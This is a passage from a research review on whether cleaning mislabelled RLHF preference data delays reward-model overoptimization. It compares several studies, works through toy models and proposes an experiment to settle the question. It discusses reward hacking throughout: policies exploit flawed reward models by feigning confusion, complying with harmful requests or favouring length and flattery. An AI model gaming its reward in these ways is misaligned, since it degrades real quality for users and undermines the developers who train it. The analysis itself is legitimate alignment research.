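By the earlier rule for close comparisons, n pairs with a fraction e of their labels flipped are worth about (1 − 2e)²n clean pairs. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL distance that the data can support grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of how much depends on the filter for 100,000 pairs with 25% of the labels flipped. The imperfect filter in the table removes 30,000 pairs, 18,000 of them mislabelled.

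| Treatment | Pairs left | Labels wrong | Worth in clean pairs | Extra KL distance supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 | – |
| Imperfect filter | 70,000 | 10% | 44,800 | 0.6 nats |
| Remove every wrong pair | 75,000 | 0% | 75,000 | 1.1 nats |
| Correct every wrong label | 100,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 1.4 nats |

In best-of-n, 1.4 nats corresponds to quadrupling n, and 0.6 nats to not quite doubling it. With 6% of labels wrong, even perfect correction would add only about 0.3 nats. The calculation assumes that flipped labels only make the data less informative, which the robot results call into question. It also assumes that the 12,000 correctly labeled pairs lost to the imperfect filter are typical, but they probably aren't, because filters tend to discard correct labels on difficult pairs. Those pairs may matter most to the reward model when the policy starts writing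 unusual answers.

Natural errors are also less evenly spread than random flips, and Pan and colleagues regard learning from such noise as an open problem. Mislabelling near-ties does little harm because the two answers are about equally good, so cleaning those labels would help less than the experiments with uniform flips suggest. Consistent errors that favour a feature such as length or flattery could do more harm than the same number of random flips, because training can increase that feature in the policy's outputs for as long as the reward model rewards it. Correcting these errors might therefore help more, though they are also harder to find.

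The synthetic set-up also makes correction look easier than it is. The right answer for a flipped label is the gold model's preference, so restoring that label corrects the data by definition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name another source of overoptimization that their set-up leaves out, the mismatch between what annotators mark and what people want. A filter that replaces human judgements with a model's could shrink or widen that mismatch, but the synthetic set-up can't measure the change because the original labels came from the gold model.

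Collecting new labels may reduce the fall in gold reward more than correcting old ones. Developers can pause training at intervals, collect comparisons of the policy's current answers, and train a fresh reward model. According to the 2022 team's formula, doing this in k equal stages raises the final gold reward by b × d × log k, provided that a and b stay the same at each stage and the distances add up. For the baseline reward model in the invented example, four stages would raise gold reward at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. The team derived this gain from their fitted curve and did not test it, but the method directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar answers.

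## Whether any study shows cleaned data delaying or reducing overoptimization

A short literature search found no study showing that cleaned preference data delay or reduce overoptimization, though one may exist. Such a study would have to train reward models on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same pool, measure gold reward at several levels of optimization, and use a judge for that measurement that had no part in the cleaning. Several of the experiments below meet two of these conditions, but none meets all three.

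| Experiment | Cleaned and uncleaned data from one pool | Gold quality at several levels | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PPO after denoising | Yes | No, only KL distance and perplexity | GPT-4, at the end |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO after flipping labels | No, labels made worse | Yes | Another reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues, CRM | Yes | No | GPT-4 |
| Pan and colleagues, SelectiveRM | Yes, with added errors | No | DeepSeek-V3 |
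| Pan and colleagues, CleanRM | Yes, with added errors | No | Not named in the main text |
| Liu and colleagues, best-of-n | No | Yes | Known correct answers |
| Yeh and Li, 13 cleaning methods | Yes | No | Reward models, some related to the voters |
| Coste and colleagues, 25% flips | No, labels made worse | Yes | The gold model that labelled the data |

### Steadier PPO runs after denoising

Wang and colleagues come closest to tracking a policy during optimisation against a cleaned reward model. They ran PPO against five of their HH-RLHF reward models: the untreated baseline, one with only the adaptive margin, and three trained with suspect labels flipped or smoothed. They trained the policy, Llama 2 7B, for 2,000 iterations without a KL penalty, which could have hidden differences between the reward models.

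KL distance rose linearly under the three denoised reward models, but quickly and erratically late in training under the baseline and margin-only models. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, also fluctuated late in training under the noisy reward models and stayed fairly steady under the denoised ones.

These curves show how far and how smoothly each policy moved, but not whether its answers got better or worse. Slower movement can look like less overoptimization even if the relationship between KL distance and quality hasn't changed. In the earlier invented example with a = 1.0 and b = 0.30, gold reward peaks at 3.1 when d is 10.3 and has fallen to 2.0 when d is 20. If two policies followed this curve at different speeds, and training stopped when one had reached 10.3 and the other 20, the slower one would look better even though both peak at the same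 distance. A developer who always trains for the same number of steps would still benefit from the slower drift, but might get the same benefit by stopping earlier.

Proxy scores can't fill the gap, because the five reward models use different score ranges, as Wang and colleagues point out. They judged quality only at the end, when GPT-4 compared answers to 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 prompts written to provoke harmful replies. All four treatments clearly beat the baseline on the harmful prompts and gained less on the helpful ones. The margin-only model was among the four, although its KL distance had been as unstable as the baseline's, so steadier training and better answers did not go together here. (The margin isn't entirely neutral about labels. Its formula asks for a smaller gap, or even a negative one, on pairs that the ten voting models ranked backwards.)

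The same paper does follow quality across several stages of optimisation, but for a different treatment. MetaRM, a method for adapting a reward model to a policy that has changed, leaves the labels alone. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy and measure how far apart the reward model scores them.
2. Adjust a temporary copy of the reward model so that it spreads those scores further apart.
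3. Compute the ordinary loss of the adjusted copy on the original preference pairs.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original reward model.

The team repeated this adaptation and PPO for four or five rounds. Human judges compared each round's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, and the table gives the percentage the new policy won.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
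|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 |

GPT-4's verdicts peaked in the same rounds. With about 100 prompts per test, each drop after the peak could be chance, though all three are in the same direction. In the dialogue tasks, the reward model's score kept rising in round 4 while judged quality fell, which is the pattern expected from overoptimization. The paper compares MetaRM with ordinary PPO only at MetaRM's best round. Running the same rounds with an untreated and a denoised reward model would have come close to showing whether cleaned data delays or reduces overoptimization.

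### Gold reward measured during PPO

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues plot gold reward throughout PPO for their 3B reward models, trained with and without 30% of the labels flipped. Gold reward is the score given by a 6.9B reward model from OpenAssistant. It kept improving with the original labels but declined later in training with the flipped ones. The policy also moved further from its starting point with the flipped labels.

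This is good evidence that extra label errors can make the decline start earlier, at least as measured in training steps. However, the experiment adds errors to data that were already noisy. The paper estimates that roughly 20 to 30% of the published HH-RLHF labels are wrong. If a quarter were already wrong, flipping 30% of the labels at random would raise the share to 40%. The plots would then compare 25% wrong labels with 40%, whereas cleaning would bring the share below 25%.

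Zhang and colleagues did not include a CRM reward model in this simulation; for CRM, they report results only from finished policies. The gold judge and PPO set-up were already in place, so a third run with a CRM reward model trained on the flipped data would have tested cleaning on the same data pool.

The two GRPO studies also report results at only a single endpoint in their main texts. Pan and colleagues say that the uncorrected reward model overfits wrong labels and "induces reward hacking", but they don't show the reward score rising while safety falls. A low final safety score could equally come from a reward model that guided the policy poorly from the start, and distinguishing the two explanations requires at least one earlier measurement.

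The set-up of the SelectiveRM experiments would also limit what cleaning could change. They train a small network on top of frozen embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each answer taken from an existing public reward model. The corrected and uncorrected versions therefore use the same features for every answer. If those features don't distinguish a strange bad answer from a good one, the small network can't learn to do so from better labels. Cleaning might have a different effect on a reward model whose weights are all trained on the cleaned data.

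### Best-of-n curves for Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues tested their second-generation reward models with best-of-n on five PPE tasks that have known answers, so the scoring did not depend on the preferences of the models that cleaned the data. Accuracy kept improving on all five tasks as n grew for every model except the 1.7B version, which did not keep improving on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

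Such curves are encouraging because best-of-n exposes a reward model's worst mistakes. As n grows, the samples are more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model scores far too highly. If such answers were common among the top-scoring ones, accuracy would start to fall.

However, PPE supplies 32 answers per prompt, and choosing the best of 32 corresponds to a KL distance of only 2.5 nats. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, overoptimization was hard to see with clean labels even at 8.4 nats. A hypothetical reward model illustrates how much overoptimization can go undetected at n = 32. In its ranking, 50% of the answers in the bottom 90% are correct, as are 80% of those in the top 10%, but only 40% of those in the top 0.1%.

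| n | KL distance | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 53% |
| 8 | 1.2 nats | 67% |
| 32 | 2.5 nats | 78% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 55% |

Up to n = 32 this reward model seems to improve steadily, yet at n = 1,000 almost all of the gain has gone.

The larger problem is that the published curves compare different reward models without a control that isolates the effect of curation. A reward model trained on the uncurated pool might also have kept improving up to n = 32. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on original, filtered and corrected labels at each stage of their curation, but report only benchmark averages for them. Testing those models on the same five tasks would provide the control, although the range of n would still be short.

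The 1.7B exception is hard to interpret. That model averages 75.2 over the seven benchmarks, while the 0.6B model averages 70.9 and still improves on GPQA. If the difference isn't noise, a more accurate reward model trained on the same data can have a worse best-of-n curve on a particular task.

The paper also reports "best-of-N" results on RMB, but here the term means that the reward model must score one preferred answer above several fixed alternatives. The 8B model trained on 26 million pairs gets 82.5% right, compared with 58.7% for version 0.2 of the first generation. This is a harder accuracy test, but it has only one level of difficulty, so it can't show whether quality rises and then falls as optimization increases.

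### Augmentation and cleaning

*RRM* (Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes robust reward model training, which aims to reduce reward hacking by adding artificial pairs to the training data rather than by cleaning it. In each added pair, an answer to the given prompt is preferred to an answer taken from a different prompt. Since the irrelevant answer may be longer or better formatted, the reward model learns to rely less on features unrelated to the prompt.

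Augmentation of this kind keeps the original pairs and their labels, including the wrong ones. It could help even if every original label were correct, because length and quality can still be closely associated in correctly labeled data. A reduction in reward hacking after augmentation is therefore not evidence that removing or flipping suspect labels would have the same effect. Combining augmentation with cleaning might work better than either alone, but an experiment would need separate runs for each to show what cleaning contributed.

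### How cleaning could move the peak

The argument for cleaning is that it removes labelling errors a policy could exploit. In an HH-RLHF pair printed by Zhang and colleagues, a user asks what it means to be antisocial, and the annotator preferred a reply claiming not to understand the question over one giving a reasonable definition. In another pair, the preferred reply explains where to hide evidence and the rejected one declines. If enough labels like these remain, the reward model will give high scores for feigning confusion or complying with harmful requests, and optimisation will push the policy towards that behaviour.

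A simplified model shows which errors matter most. Suppose that answers differ only in correctness and length, measured from the starting policy's averages. Both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and true quality is

correctness + 0.5 × length − 0.25 × length²

Longer answers are better up to a point and then get worse. Suppose also that the reward model can learn only one weight for each feature, and that correct labels teach it weights of 1 and 0.5. Optimisation moves the policy's averages in proportion to these weights. Moving them by x and y costs (x² + y²)/2 nats of KL distance and changes gold reward by

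x + 0.5y − 0.25y²

The peak then depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

| Labels | Weights for correctness and length | KL distance at peak | Gold reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 and 0.5 | 62.5 nats | 6.3 |
| Random flips | 0.6 and 0.3 | 62.5 nats | 6.3 |
| Annotators favour length | 1 and 1 | 9.0 nats | 2.3 |
| Same, with half of the bias removed | 1 and 0.75 | 18.7 nats | 3.4 |
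| Same, after a filter that favours length even more | 1 and 1.33 | 4.9 nats | 1.6 |

Removing half of the length bias doubles the KL distance at which gold reward peaks, and removing all of it moves the peak much further out. Even with perfect labels, gold reward still peaks and then falls, because the reward model never learns that very long answers are bad.

With unlimited data, random flips don't move the peak, because they shrink both weights without changing their ratio. In a finite data set, flips also change each weight by chance, which alters the ratio and can bring the peak closer. This would fit the results of Coste and colleagues, where random flips made overoptimization visible and penalising disagreement between reward models removed it.

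The same reasoning suggests that most current filters would have a modest effect. They find isolated errors most easily, and when data is plentiful, removing those errors should move the peak less than removing other kinds.

### What a filter can miss or remove

If the filter shares the annotators' bias, it will keep the biased labels and may discard correct ones that contradict them, as in the last row of the table. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail in a related way when errors systematically resemble a real preference.

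Filters may also delete rare or difficult cases with little effect on the usual tests. Suppose that 1% of pairs concern an unusual kind of request. A reward model has high loss on these pairs early in training, so a filter that drops the fifth of pairs with the highest loss could remove them all. If accuracy on such requests fell from 80% to chance, overall held-out accuracy would drop by only 0.3 points, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide the drop. The reward model would then give the policy no useful guidance on those requests, and more optimisation would give the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

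Most importantly, correct labels on old answers may provide little information about new ones. The mathematical guarantees for Pan and colleagues' two methods have the same limit. For SelectiveRM, the proof bounds the reward model's error on answers the filter keeps, so it doesn't cover discarded answers. The guarantee for CleanRM is at best that it matches training on correct labels, and gold reward fell even with correct labels in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

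The MetaRM experiments support this objection. Wang and colleagues found that once the policy had changed, their reward model barely distinguished between different answers to the same prompt. Adapting the reward model to those answers, without correcting any labels, produced better policies than ordinary PPO. In human comparisons at its best round, MetaRM won 58% and lost 18% on harmlessness, and won 67% and lost 5% on helpfulness. Part of this gain may come from the additional rounds of training, but the result still suggests that a reward model can go wrong in ways that better labels on the original pairs would not fix.

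Both arguments could be right about different data. Cleaning should help most when annotators made systematic mistakes that the filter doesn't repeat and when the policy's answers stay similar to those in the data, and least when the labels are already good or the policy starts producing kinds of answer that the data doesn't cover.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would start with one pool of preference pairs whose correct labels are known, which a gold model could supply. Researchers would add both random errors and systematic ones, such as a preference for longer answers. They would then train reward models on four versions of the pool: the data with these errors, the same data after a realistic filter, a random subset the same size as the filtered set, and the full set with every label corrected.

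| Comparison | What a later peak in the second version would show |
|---|---|
| Raw and fully corrected | Label errors bring overoptimization forward |
| Raw and filtered | The filter delays overoptimization in practice |
| Random subset and filtered | The choice of pairs matters, apart from the smaller size |
| Filtered and fully corrected | The filter leaves part of the possible benefit unclaimed |

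If the fully corrected version peaked at the same KL distance as the raw one, fixing labels with a filter would probably not help on that pool. If the corrected version peaked later but the filtered version did not, the problem would be the filter.

All the reward models should start from the same base model and use the same number of gradient updates. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. With five runs per version, the difference between two average peaks has a standard error of about 0.63 times the standard deviation between runs. The average peak would therefore have to move by about 1.3 standard deviations for the difference to reach two standard errors.

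For best-of-n, the researchers can sample a large number N of answers to each prompt once and reuse them for every n. After sorting the answers from lowest to highest proxy reward, the chance that the answer at rank i is the best of n drawn at random is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With four answers and n = 2, the chances from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the whole curve from one set of samples. The curve should extend to at least 10 nats, or n of about 60,000. Small reward models would make the test cheaper, since gold reward usually peaks earlier under them.

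Researchers should continue PPO until gold reward has clearly fallen in every version. If one curve were still rising at the end, they would know only that its peak lies further out. They should run PPO without a KL penalty, compare gold reward at equal KL distances and put all proxy rewards on a common scale.

The gold judge should share neither a base model nor training data with the models in the filter. People should also compare answers from before, at and after the apparent peak, in case the judge misses some flaws. A second pool with ordinary human labels would test whether the result holds for natural errors. People with search tools and enough time would need to relabel that pool carefully to produce the fully corrected version, which probably limits it to a few thousand pairs.

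Testing both best-of-n and PPO would also help explain the result. If corrected labels delayed the peak only under best-of-n, the remaining decline under PPO would probably come from answers unfamiliar to the reward model, because PPO changes the policy itself.
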